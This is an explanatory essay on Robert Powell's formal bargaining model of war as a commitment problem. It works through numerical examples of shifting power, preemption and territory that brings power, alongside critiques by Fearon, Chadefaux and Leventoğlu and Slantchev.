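# Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006): the formal model and its conditions

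## Why costly wars are a puzzle, and what Powell assumes

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem*, published in the journal *International Organization* in 2006, belongs to the bargaining theory of war, a branch of political science that treats war as a breakdown in negotiations over territory or some other prize. Powell, an American political scientist, asks why two states would fight even if each knew the other's strength, costs and aims. He answers that a large, rapid shift in power can limit what the rising state can credibly promise. The argument is mathematical, but most of it uses little more than fractions and expected values.

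War destroys things, so there is less to share after the fighting than before it. There is therefore usually some division of the larger prewar total that would have given each side more than it can expect from war. Yet states sometimes fail to agree on such a division, and Powell calls this the inefficiency puzzle. It applies to victors as well as to the defeated, because a state that wins a province after a year of fighting would have done better to receive the same province without fighting.

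Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated the puzzle with an example. Two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either may instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. The fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The splits that both prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range. Fearon proved that such a range exists whenever war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side is risk-seeking.

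Several familiar explanations of war don't solve this puzzle. The absence of a world government explains why nobody stops states from fighting, but not why the states themselves don't choose a settlement that avoids the costs of war. Leaders who expect to gain more from a war than it costs them have a reason to prefer war to the status quo, but not to a settlement that gives them what they expect to gain by fighting, without the costs. Fearon set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from wars while their citizens bear the costs, and asked why states that act as single, rational decision-makers might still fight.

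Fearon found three possible answers. The first is that states may hold private information, for instance about the quality of their troops, and have reason to conceal or exaggerate it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance. The Japanese knew more about both armies but had no good way to share this knowledge. The Russians would not have believed a mere announcement, and revealing enough of the war plan to convince them might have ruined it.

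The prize may also be impossible to divide, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that it mattered much, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The United States, for example, paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska.

Powell develops the remaining answer, the commitment problem. In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some agreement to war, but at least one would later gain by breaking the agreement, and nothing can bind that side to it. No court has the power to make two states comply with an agreement, as a court can with two firms that sign a contract.

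### The one-round game

Powell begins with a simple game, in the technical sense of a description of who can act when, what choices each player has, and what each player gets from each outcome. Two states share a territory whose total value is 1. State 1 holds 0.1 and state 2 holds 0.9. State 2 proposes a new division that would give state 1 a share x. State 1 can accept, go to war, or reject the offer without fighting. If it rejects the offer without fighting, state 2 can attack or leave the division as it is.

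War is a gamble in which the winner takes the whole territory. State 1 wins with probability p, and state 2 wins otherwise. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, whoever wins. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, war is worth p(1 − d) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to state 1 and (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to state 2. State 1 is dissatisfied, in Powell's sense, because 0.24 is more than the 0.1 it now holds, so its threat to fight is believable. State 2 does not want to attack because it already holds 0.9.

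If state 2 knows all these numbers, it offers exactly 0.24, because a lower offer brings war and a higher one gives away more than necessary. State 1 is indifferent between accepting this offer and fighting, but Powell notes that it is sure to accept in equilibrium, when each side's plan is a best response to the other's. State 2 gives up 0.14 of the territory and keeps 0.76, compared with the 0.56 it could expect from fighting.

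The difference, 0.2, equals d. In general, a concession leaves state 2 with 1 − p(1 − d), while war gives it (1 − p)(1 − d), which is d less. Because state 2 makes the only offer, state 1 gets the value of a war whether it fights or not, and state 2 gets everything that peace saves. The bargaining range for state 1 runs from 0.24 to 0.44 of the territory, and state 1 would have asked for 0.44 if it had made the only offer.

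The size of the concession does not change the result. Suppose state 1 would win nine times in ten. It would demand 0.72, and state 2 would concede it, because the remaining 0.28 is more than the 0.08 state 2 could expect from war. As long as war is costly, a fully informed state 2 always concedes.

This changes if state 2 is uncertain about p. Suppose it believes p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, while state 1 knows which. A strong state 1 (p = 0.6) will fight if offered less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. State 2 can offer 0.48 and keep 0.52 for certain, or it can offer 0.24, which only a weak state 1 would accept. With the lower offer, state 2 has an even chance of keeping 0.76 or fighting a war worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to it, for an average of 0.54. This is slightly more than 0.52, so a rational state 2 makes the lower offer and accepts a 50% chance of war. Asking state 1 how strong it is wouldn't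 help, because a weak state 1 would claim to be strong to get the larger offer. But if state 2 could learn the truth, it would offer just enough for state 1 to accept, and there would be no war.

### Why Powell assumes complete information

Complete information means that both sides know each other's strength, costs and aims. Powell assumed it, even though it guarantees peace in the one-round game, because of how other authors had used such games. Most of them started from a model in which fully informed states never fight, then added uncertainty to produce war. Uncertainty is the only possible cause of war in such a model, because its starting assumptions exclude the others. Powell thought that this approach explained long wars poorly and led to a strange reading of some famous ones.

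Powell relies on a later study by Fearon for his point about long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. If ignorance keeps such wars going, each side must still have something important to learn about the other after years of combat. Fearon doubted this because fighters on both sides usually have an accurate idea by then of what the enemy can do and how determined it is. The durations alone do not establish this, so the objection depends on Fearon's judgement about what fighters know. It also applies mainly to civil wars, since the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more.

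Powell's historical case is the conflict between Britain and Germany from 1938 to 1940. He accepts that the British were deeply uncertain about Hitler. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, said this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to that conclusion. Britain and France then made larger and larger concessions, as one would expect of states trying to find out how much they had to concede to avoid war.

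In Powell's reading, British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted, and surer that they would not grant it, after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." This does not fit a purely informational account, in which war came because British leaders misjudged what would satisfy Hitler and offered too little. In the one-round game, a fully informed state 2 can always avoid war with an offer it prefers to fighting.

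There was uncertainty in Berlin too, which Powell examines in an appendix. Hitler may have attacked Poland only because he expected Britain to back down, as it had over Czechoslovakia. On 22 August 1939 he told his commanders that the West would probably not intervene. On 25 August he ordered the attack for the next day, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell admits that, on the evidence from before the summer of 1940, Hitler may have been willing to fight Britain if he had to, or may have taken a risk he would have declined had he known the British would stand firm. Powell doubts that Hitler would have forced the Polish crisis in the spring of 1939 if he had been certain of British resistance, since Germany's armament programme was to be complete only in 1943 or 1944.

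Powell thinks these doubts concern the timing of the war. He looks for its cause in the summer of 1940, when France had fallen, Britain still refused to negotiate, and Hitler ordered an air offensive and preparations for a landing. He argues that by then Hitler was attacking Britain because it stood firm, and no longer because he was unsure whether it would.

This is less secure than Powell makes it sound. He reports that soon after the fall of France, Hitler believed Britain probably needed "one more demonstration of our military might before she gives in", which was a wrong guess about British resolve. A decision to escalate a war is also only indirect evidence about why the war began. Powell's account of Britain is stronger. British leaders moved towards war as they learned more, which cannot happen in models where better knowledge always brings peace. This shows that something other than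 British ignorance stood in the way of a deal, but not that it was a commitment problem.

Assuming complete information works like a control in an experiment: if war still occurs in a model without ignorance, ignorance did not cause it. Powell does not suggest that real states are fully informed, or that informational explanations are mistaken. Uncertainty and commitment problems often occur together, and an insurgency may start because of uncertainty and continue because of a commitment problem. The assumption also leaves room for detail elsewhere, since private information makes models so complicated that modellers have to simplify everything else. Powell cites the economists Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere, who showed that in bargaining games with private information almost any behaviour is consistent with some equilibrium. An informational explanation is therefore hard to rule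 out by logic for any war, and Powell concedes that the choice between explanations may depend on which is more convincing over a set of cases.

Fully informed states make peace in the one-round game, so under this assumption Powell needs another source of war. He finds one by letting the game run over many rounds while p changes. He first has to address the possibility that an indivisible prize could cause war without any change in p.

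### Why an indivisible prize is not a separate cause

In Powell's one-round game, x can be any fraction of the territory, so the model does not depend on indivisible stakes, though this is a common misreading. Powell discusses indivisibility as a rival explanation and claims that it is really a commitment problem.

Suppose that one state or the other must have the whole territory. The possible settlements, with p = 0.3 and d = 0.2 as before, are these:

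| How the states settle the dispute | State 1 expects | State 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 receives everything | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 receives everything | 0 | 1 |
| War | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Costless draw with the odds of the war | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each state would rather fight than let the other have the whole territory. If the only alternatives to war were giving all of it to one state or the other, the bargaining range would be empty and war would not be a puzzle. Powell replies that war is itself a way of allocating an indivisible object by chance, and a wasteful one. The states could instead draw lots, with a 0.3 chance for state 1 and a 0.7 chance for state 2. Each would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, and the territory would be intact.

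The reasoning does not depend on the details of the game. However complicated the fight between two fully informed states, each has some probability of prevailing and some expected losses. Both would do better with a lottery that had the same probabilities and no losses. Complete information matters because it ensures that the two sides agree on the odds.

When the states draw lots, nothing binds the loser to the result. The loser gets nothing but can still go to war, for an expected payoff of 0.24 if it is state 1 or 0.56 if it is state 2. Both states foresee this, so neither has any reason to trust the draw. Powell compares the draw to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

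One can accept all this and still think that divisibility matters. If the states can divide the territory, the settlement that gives state 1 its 0.24 needs no enforcement, because neither side could gain by attacking afterwards. If the territory is indivisible, somebody must enforce any settlement that both states prefer to war. Since neither situation has an enforcer, a historian might reasonably cite the indivisible prize to explain why one dispute ended in war and another did not. Powell's claim is about what blocks the agreement, and there he seems right, because a court that could enforce the draw would prevent the war even though the prize was still indivisible.

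Powell makes the same argument about risk-accepting states. Fearon's proof assumed that a state likes half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all of it. A risk-accepting state prefers the gamble, so there may be no fixed division that both sides accept. Suppose each state values a share x at x², so that the whole prize is worth four times as much as half. War gives state 1 a 0.3 chance of the surviving 0.8, which is worth 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192, as much as a certain share of about 0.44. War is worth 0.448 to state 2, as much as a certain share of about 0.67. These shares add up to more than 1, so no division gives both states as much as they expect from war. But the costless draw, which offers the whole prize at the same odds, is worth 0.3 to state 1 and 0.7 to state 2, so both prefer it to war. Powell adds that when striking first brings large advantages, there are likewise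 agreements that both sides prefer to war but cannot trust each other to keep.

Powell therefore counts two rationalist explanations of war, private information and commitment problems, where Fearon had listed three. Their views are close, since Fearon had already suggested that states might draw lots or take turns, and had mentioned Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

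Work on ethnic and religious conflict is further from Powell's. Hassner's *War on Sacred Grounds* (updated edition, 2025) examines disputes over holy places, such as those in Jerusalem and Ayodhya. Powell cites earlier work in which Hassner argued that people often see sacred sites as inherently indivisible. Goddard, in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), holds that territory comes to appear indivisible through the way the parties justify their claims. They choose justifications to gain a bargaining advantage, but these can then leave them unable to back down. Powell thinks it is a real question why states bargain harder over some things than others, but he separates it from the question of why they fight. Hassner's cases give Powell some support, since they include compromises that reduced conflict in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979.

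Toft's *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001) presents the hardest case for Powell. Toft argues that ethnic war is likely when a minority demands sovereignty over the land it lives on and the state regards that land as indivisible. The minority sees its homeland as part of what makes it a distinct people, while the state fears that independence for one group will encourage others to demand it. Between 1991 and 1994, Moscow feared setting such a precedent in both Chechnya and Tatarstan. The Chechens, who were concentrated in their region, demanded independence, while the more dispersed Tatars asked only for greater autonomy. War broke out only over Chechnya. Toft also doubts that side payments can make every issue divisible, noting that Algerians, Palestinians and Chechens, among others, refused them.

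Powell's draw requires no side payments, so those refusals do not refute him. But the draw must be equivalent to a war with the same odds, and a government in the position Toft describes may not see it that way. Losing a province by drawing lots would invite other groups to try the same, while losing it after a long war may discourage them. Powell could answer that this is private information again, because Fearon treats a war fought for reputation as an attempt to convince onlookers of a toughness they cannot observe. That answer does not cover a people who would think it shameful to stake their homeland on a draw at all. They care about the procedure itself, and Powell's proof covers only states that care about who gets the territory and how much of it the fighting destroys.

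## How a large, rapid shift in power defeats every bargain

In Powell's many-period game, state 1 grows stronger over time, so state 2 must choose between fighting at its current odds and accepting whatever a stronger state 1 will leave it later.

In Powell's model, benefits arrive in every period, like the yearly revenue of a province. The states can divide today's benefits but cannot commit to a division of later ones. Each state can use force to lock in an expected share of the remaining benefits, but doing so destroys some of them. The amount each state can lock in changes over time.

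### The most that a rising state can promise

Let the benefits of each period be worth 1. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to next period's benefits relative to today's. If δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. All present and future benefits together are worth

B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ),

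which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

A state's lock-in value, M, is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other state does, which Powell calls by the game theorists' term, minmax payoff. A state secures it here by fighting, because the winner takes all the benefits from then on, apart from the fraction d that the war destroys. State 1's lock-in value is therefore M₁ = p(1 − d)B. With B = 10, p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, state 1 can lock in 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 and state 2 can lock in 0.56 × 10 = 5.6, for a total of 8. The remaining 2 is the bargaining surplus, which equals what the states save by not fighting.

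Now suppose p rises by Δ before the next period and then stays constant. With Δ = 0.4, state 1 would win a war today with probability 0.3 but would win one next period with probability 0.7. Many agreements would still be better than war for both sides. For example, state 1 could promise 60% of the benefits in every period to state 2, which would be worth 6 to state 2 and 4 to state 1, compared with the 5.6 and 2.4 they expect from fighting today. But once p has risen to 0.7, state 1 can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 from war and only 4 from keeping its promise. It would then demand better terms, and state 2 can foresee this.

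State 1 can credibly offer much less than 60%. It can hand over all of this period's benefits, worth 1. From the next period on it will not accept less than its new lock-in value, M₁(t+1), so it can leave state 2 at most B − M₁(t+1). State 2 discounts this amount by δ because it starts a period later. State 1's best credible offer is therefore

1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

With Δ = 0.4, this comes to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5.6) = 4.96. State 2 can get 5.6 by fighting now, so it fights. State 1 cannot prevent this by offering more, because 4.96 is what state 2 gets if state 1 gives up everything today and keeps the bare minimum afterwards. If Δ were 0.2, state 1's future lock-in value would be 4 and its best credible offer would be 6.4, which is more than state 2 could get from war.

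### The inefficiency condition

State 2 is sure to fight if M₂(t), its lock-in value today, is larger than the best credible offer:

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Today's benefits plus the discounted value of all later ones make up the total, so 1 + δB = B, and the right-hand side becomes B − δM₁(t+1). Subtracting M₁(t) from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

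The left-hand side is how much state 1's lock-in value grows over one period, with next period's value discounted, and the right-hand side is the bargaining surplus. In the example with Δ = 0.4, the growth is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the surplus is 2, so war is certain. With Δ = 0.2, the growth is only 1.2.

One can also treat the two lock-in values as claims on the same total. When Δ = 0.4, state 2 can claim 5.6 by fighting today, and state 1 can claim 5.6 by fighting next period, which is worth 5.04 today. Together the claims are worth 10.64, more than the 10 available to divide.

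For very patient states, with δ close to 1, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d. The left-hand side is the share of the total benefits that state 2 gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, and the right-hand side is the share that war destroys. The more destructive war is, the larger the shift must be. Δ must exceed about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the benefits (d = 0.1) and 0.25 if it destroys a fifth (d = 0.2). If war destroys half of them, no shift can meet the condition. The starting value of p doesn't affect the condition, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 is as dangerous as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

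When the states are less patient, a larger shift is necessary:

| δ | Δ | State 2 can lock in | Best credible offer | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 6.4 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 5.68 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.96 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 10.88 | Yes |

Patience makes war more likely in this model, even though patient players usually find it easier to cooperate. State 1 can give only this period's benefits without relying on a promise. These are a tenth of the total when δ = 0.9 and a twentieth when δ = 0.95, so state 1 has to rely more on promises when the states are more patient. The smallest shift that guarantees war falls from about 0.31 at δ = 0.9 to about 0.28 at δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.5, the condition that guarantees war would not be met even if state 1 became certain to win.

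The shift must also be rapid, because Δ measures the change within a single period. The same rise of 0.4 spread evenly over four periods would not meet the condition in any of them.

### The general theorem

The inefficiency condition is a special case of a theorem that Powell proved in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). The theorem concerns stochastic games, in which the players' choices and payoffs can change between periods, depending on the previous situation, the players' actions and chance. Both players always know the current situation. When the change is random, the condition uses the expected value of next period's lock-in instead of a known value.

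Powell arrived at the theorem by comparing models from different fields. In one, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs a country whose rich elite would lose little by mounting a coup during an economic slump. The poor would like to prevent the coup by keeping taxes low, but one period of low taxes would not satisfy the rich, and the poor will have no reason to keep taxes low once the economy recovers and the threat of a coup disappears. The rich therefore strike during the slump. In Fearon's model of civil war, rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak, because it will probably be strong in the next period and take back its concessions.

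Powell proved that a game has no equilibrium free of waste if every course of play without waste at some point reaches a situation in which the condition holds. The proof is mostly subtraction. If the players waste nothing, their payoffs add up to at most B. One player is sure to get at least its minimum payoff in the current period plus its discounted lock-in value for the next. The other can get no more than the remainder. If it could lock in more than that by force, it would do so, and play would no longer be free of waste.

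The proof does not depend on who makes the offers, in what order or how often. The theorem holds under any bargaining procedure that leaves each side free to fight, so a mediator could not help merely by proposing a better procedure. The theorem also rules out every peaceful equilibrium. Some other games with complete information have both peaceful and violent equilibria, and anyone who uses them to explain war must also explain why the players end up in a violent one that is worse for both. But in general the theorem guarantees only that some waste will occur at some point with some probability. The stronger result, that state 2 attacks at once, comes from the simple case of a single shift that both states foresee.

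The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. In a model from one of Powell's earlier books, the declining state makes the offers, but the rising state can reject them and keep what it already holds. With these rules, δ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.3 lead to war even though the condition narrowly fails. State 1 already holds 0.1 of the territory, so state 2 can get only 0.9 of the first period's benefits. This lowers the value of peace to state 2 from 5.68 to 5.58, slightly less than the 5.6 it can get by fighting. Powell showed that the gap between the condition and the exact requirement for war closes as δ approaches 1. In Fearon's model of civil war, the two are identical.

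The condition can never hold in an unchanging repeated game. Each player's lock-in value is then the same in every period, so the left-hand side becomes −(1 − δ)M₁, which is at most zero. In the running case with no shift, it is −0.24. The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the players could not both receive lock-in values that added up to more than the total. This agrees with the folk theorem, a standard result that sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can always sustain some outcome without waste. In Powell's theory, the absence of an enforcer can therefore cause war only if the amounts that the states can lock in also change.

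### Contracts, payments and the source of the shift

This result depends on the assumption that nothing can bind the states. If an outside power could hold state 1 to the 60% agreement, both states would prefer that agreement to war, even with Δ = 0.4. With such enforcement, some agreement that both prefer to war would exist for any Δ, because peace always saves the 2 that war would destroy.

The limit on what state 1 can pay in one period matters almost as much. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell calls it a kind of "liquidity constraint", like that of a person with good prospects but little cash. With Δ = 0.4, state 1 falls short by 5.6 − 4.96 = 0.64. It would willingly pay this, since peace gives it at least 5.04 in today's terms and war only 2.4. Powell notes that access to capital markets or help from third parties would ease the problem. A loan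 could close the gap only if the lender had a way to make state 1 repay that state 2 lacks. Foreign aid could close it without any need for repayment.

The same chapter includes a version in which the size of each period's benefits varies randomly, and war destroys all of the current period's benefits and part of the later ones. The amount the declining side must receive to keep it from fighting then depends on how much power it is about to lose, but not on the size of the current benefits. When those benefits are small, they may not cover that amount, so a shift in power that would pass peacefully in a good period can lead to war in a bad one.

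The assumption that the shift is exogenous, or set outside the model so that neither state can influence it, is more doubtful. Powell acknowledged in 2004 that he had treated these shifts as a "black box". He later added that states choose how much to spend on arms, so a state that suffers an economic setback could spend a larger share of its remaining wealth on its army. A large change in wealth might then produce only a small change in power.

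Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not agree to limit its rise. States have done this by accepting demilitarised zones and giving up armament programmes. Chadefaux shows that, with complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over what determines their power. In the running example, state 1 could limit its rise to 0.3 instead of 0.4. State 2 could then expect up to 5.68 from peace, and state 1 would still get at least 4.32, far more than the 2.4 it expects from war. But the limit has to be hard to reverse, since state 1 would later gain by removing it.

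In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an argument he made with Alexandre Debs that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment and few from economic growth. A state considering whether to arm can foresee that its rival would respond with a preventive war, so if the rival can see perfectly whether the state arms, the state will not arm and there will be no war. Preventive war then requires uncertainty about the investment, which is an informational problem of the kind Powell had set aside.

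Neither argument affects Powell's algebra, but together they narrow the cases it applies to. With complete information, his mechanism requires a rise in power that state 1 cannot restrain, or at least not lastingly.

### How fighting could end a commitment problem

In Powell's model, war is a single lottery that eliminates one of the states, which also ends the commitment problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars do not end this way. By their count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991 (64%) ended without a total military victory. In these wars, two states that could both have fought on made a bargain they had been unable to make before. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that a theory of war must explain what the fighting changed. If states can make peace while the commitment problem remains, it is hard to see how that problem could have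 caused the war.

Their own model keeps complete information but replaces the lottery with a series of battles. Two players each have their own resources and dispute a prize. In each period they can agree to redistribute everything, and then each decides whether to attack without knowing what the other will do. If neither attacks, the game ends in peace. Otherwise they fight a battle, which uses up resources on both sides and may cause one player to collapse, leaving everything to the other. A player who attacks while the other holds back runs no risk of collapse in that battle, so holding back shifts power to the opponent.

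In this model, peace holds only if a player who considers breaking a settlement with a surprise attack expects enough losses from later battles to make the attack unprofitable. A threat to fight until one side is exhausted would best deter such attacks, but neither player believes it, because both would rather settle at the next opportunity. The prospect of an early settlement therefore makes a surprise attack less risky and helps to prevent peace now.

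Leventoğlu and Slantchev give an example in which each player starts with resources of 30 and the prize is worth 12. Every battle costs each player 1 and carries an 18% chance that one of them collapses. If both survive, they fight twelve battles and make peace in period 13. In period 12, an equal settlement would give each player 25, but a surprise attack is worth about 28.3 because the players would settle in the next period if neither had collapsed. In period 13, an equal settlement gives each player 24 and a surprise attack is worth only about 23.97, because the total at stake has shrunk and the next chance of peace would not come until period 20. By period 13 the players have together spent 24 on a prize worth 12, and each would have been better off conceding the prize at the start and keeping its 30.

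Their version of Powell's condition holds only in the first five periods, but the players fight seven more battles after that because they cannot credibly threaten a longer war. These later battles are another case of war without the condition, and they support the authors' view that the size of a power shift depends partly on how the players expect each other to respond.

In the model, fighting can end a commitment problem without destroying either side, but the example fits the historical record poorly. The chance that both players survive twelve battles is 0.82 to the twelfth power, or about 9%. In the remaining 91% of cases, the war ends with the collapse of one side, an outcome that Leventoğlu and Slantchev consider rare. These odds depend on the numbers chosen for the example.

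How far their solution applies to a rising state is also uncertain. They think it has wider implications because other shifts in power work in the same way. But each battle in their model destroys a fixed amount, which is a growing share of what is left: 2 out of 72 at the start and 2 out of 48 in period 13. In Powell's model, war destroys a fixed fraction. If the benefits of each period shrank from 1 to 0.8, the lock-in values and the bargaining surplus would all shrink by a fifth, so the inefficiency condition would still hold. A war between a rising and a declining state would need to end for some other reason. The fighting might destroy whatever was making state 1 stronger, or the rise might end by itself, since Powell's states can bargain peacefully once p has stopped changing.

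## One condition applied to three kinds of war

In 1995 Fearon described three situations in which states cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. One state may be growing stronger, striking first may bring a large advantage, or the disputed territory may itself be a source of power. Powell argues that the inefficiency condition explains war in all three, although the shift in power has a different cause in each.

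A declining state starts a preventive war so that it won't have to face a stronger rival later. The shift in power comes from outside the bargaining, for example from faster economic growth or political development in one of the states. The worked example, in which state 2 attacked before state 1's chance of winning could rise from 0.3 to 0.7, was a preventive war. In the other two situations, the states cause the shift themselves through their actions while bargaining.

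### How talking gives away the first strike

A preemptive war is one that a state begins to gain the advantage of striking first. Suppose that attacking raises a state's chance of winning by f, and that waiting for the other side to attack lowers it by f. State 1 then wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if state 2 does. State 1 will live with a share x of the territory only if x is at least (p + f)(1 − d), the value of its own surprise attack. State 2 can make the same calculation, and it will concede at most (p − f)(1 − d) + d. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the limits are:

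| f | State 1 needs at least | State 2 will concede at most | Is there a stable division? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.32 | No |

In general, no stable division exists when 2f(1 − d) is larger than d, which here means an f above 0.125.

War is still wasteful when f = 0.15. If state 1 strikes first, it can expect 0.36 and state 2 can expect 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, so both would do better if they split the territory, with 0.4 for state 1 and 0.6 for state 2. But state 2 could get 0.68 by attacking while state 1 kept to this agreement, so the agreement would not last.

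Powell uses a game in which the states take turns attacking or negotiating to show how this involves a shift in power. A state that negotiates gives up its chance to strike first that turn and lets the other state have one. In an example with f = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, all present and future benefits are worth 10. When it is state 2's turn, state 1's lock-in value is only 0.15 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.2, because state 2 may attack at once. If state 2 negotiates instead, state 1 can strike first, which raises its lock-in value to 0.45 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.6. The discounted growth is 0.9 × 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.04, slightly more than the bargaining surplus of 2, so state 2 attacks. With f = 0.1, the growth is only 1.28, which is less than the surplus.

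For very patient states, the condition becomes 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the condition for preventive war with 2f in place of Δ. Patience is a mild assumption here, because a round of negotiation in a crisis may last only days. The advantage switches sides every turn, so neither state has to be rising in the long run, and the condition could hold even if both states' armies and economies never changed.

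### Territory that brings power

Some prizes strengthen whoever holds them. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967. A state that gives up such territory is weaker when the next demand comes, so it might seem that the state would fight over even a small concession unless the other side could promise to ask for nothing more.

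In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) found that this reasoning usually fails. In his model, state 1 announces a new division of the territory each round, and state 2 accepts it or goes to war. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, because it has not had time to make military use of what it is demanding. Both states have complete information, and war costs each a fixed amount. If state 1's chance of winning changes smoothly with its territory, the states never fight. State 1 can always find a demand small enough that state 2 loses no more by accepting it than by fighting, and state 1 prefers making that demand to starting a war.

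State 1 thus takes the territory slice by slice, a method known as salami tactics. Suppose its chance of winning equals its share of the territory, δ = 0.9, and a war would cost state 2 as much as the whole territory yields in one period. By Fearon's formula, state 1 then takes 0.01 of the territory in each period until state 2 has nothing left. If territory had no effect on power, state 1 would take 0.1 at once and then stop. State 2 therefore resists more when a concession would weaken it, but this makes the slices smaller and doesn't lead to war.

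The military value of land determines how far the process goes. If a little extra land greatly improves a state's odds of winning when the two sides are nearly equal, the larger state gradually absorbs most or all of the smaller one. If extra land matters less, the concessions lead to a stable division, because the conceding state loses territory faster than power and becomes more willing to fight for the rest. Peace in this model means only that nothing is wasted, and a state can disappear under it.

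The result changes if power jumps at some point. Suppose state 1 holds 0.1 of the territory, up to a mountain pass, and has a 0.3 chance of winning. It is dissatisfied because it could expect 0.24 from war. But any further concession includes the pass, so even the smallest one raises state 1's chance of winning by the full amount of the jump. Fearon adds that rivers, border fortifications and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights could have the same effect. Territory that changes hands only in whole units, such as islands, could too, and very patient states may then fight no matter how small the units are. Indivisibility matters in this case because it prevents power from shifting gradually.

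A jump leads to war only when one state is dissatisfied with the existing division. Fearon finds that this happens when power is moderately unequal, if both states are equally good at turning land into military strength. A rough balance gives neither side a reason to fight, and a very weak state is not worth fighting or cannot usefully resist. He offers this as the missing step in the old argument that imbalances of power cause wars. Critics had asked why the weaker side would not make concessions, and he answers that it may be unable to make a small one.

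### Why it matters who makes the offers

In Fearon's model, a jump of any size leads to war if the states are patient enough. Powell thought this would be an important finding if it were robust, because rivers and mountain ranges are common. He objected that the result depends on how the model treats the costs of war. As the states become more patient (δ approaches 1), the total benefits grow without limit while the cost of war stays fixed, so the cost becomes negligible relative to the benefits. Powell therefore let war destroy a fraction d of the benefits, as in his other examples. He found in an appendix that the size of the jump needed for war then depends on which state makes the offers.

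Suppose state 2, which has to give way, makes the offers. It offers state 1 the least it will accept and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If the jump is J, state 2 keeps 0.76 − 0.8J of the benefits after the concession, compared with the 0.56 it could expect from fighting beforehand. For very patient states, war is then certain only if J is larger than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here.

If the dissatisfied state 1 makes the offers, state 2 gets no share of what peace saves. After losing the pass, state 2 can expect only what it could get by fighting without it, 0.56 − 0.8J. This is less than 0.56 however small J is, so very patient states fight over any jump. With δ = 0.9, state 2 still gains something from one more period of peace, but a jump of 0.05 is enough to cause war.

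The inefficiency condition is the same whichever state makes the offers. For very patient states, it requires a jump of more than 0.25. A jump of 0.1 fails the condition but still leads to war if state 1 makes the offers, so the condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. In the earlier example, the gap between the condition and the actual threshold for war closed as the states became more patient, but here it stays open. The bargaining procedure therefore matters for jumps too small to meet the condition, and a mediator could prevent a war by letting state 2 make the offers.

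The appendix also weakens Powell's objection that the result about small jumps is "not robust", because he reproduces it there, with a war that remains costly, whenever the dissatisfied state makes the offers. This may be common. Fearon suggests thinking of a demand in his model as a land grab that presents the other side with a fait accompli, and a state that seizes land this way is in effect making the offers. Neither author estimates how much the loss of the Golan Heights or of Czechoslovakia changed anyone's chances in a war, so these cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it.

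### Bargaining over power itself

If states can cause a shift in power, they may also be able to prevent one. Chadefaux objects that a rising state could agree to limit its rise. The objection rests on a two-period model in which each offer divides both the territory and military resources, which are useful only for fighting. The rising state can hand over enough of these resources in the first period to limit what it could demand in the second. It does not have to promise restraint, because it will be too weak to demand more. This works however large or rapid the shift would have been.

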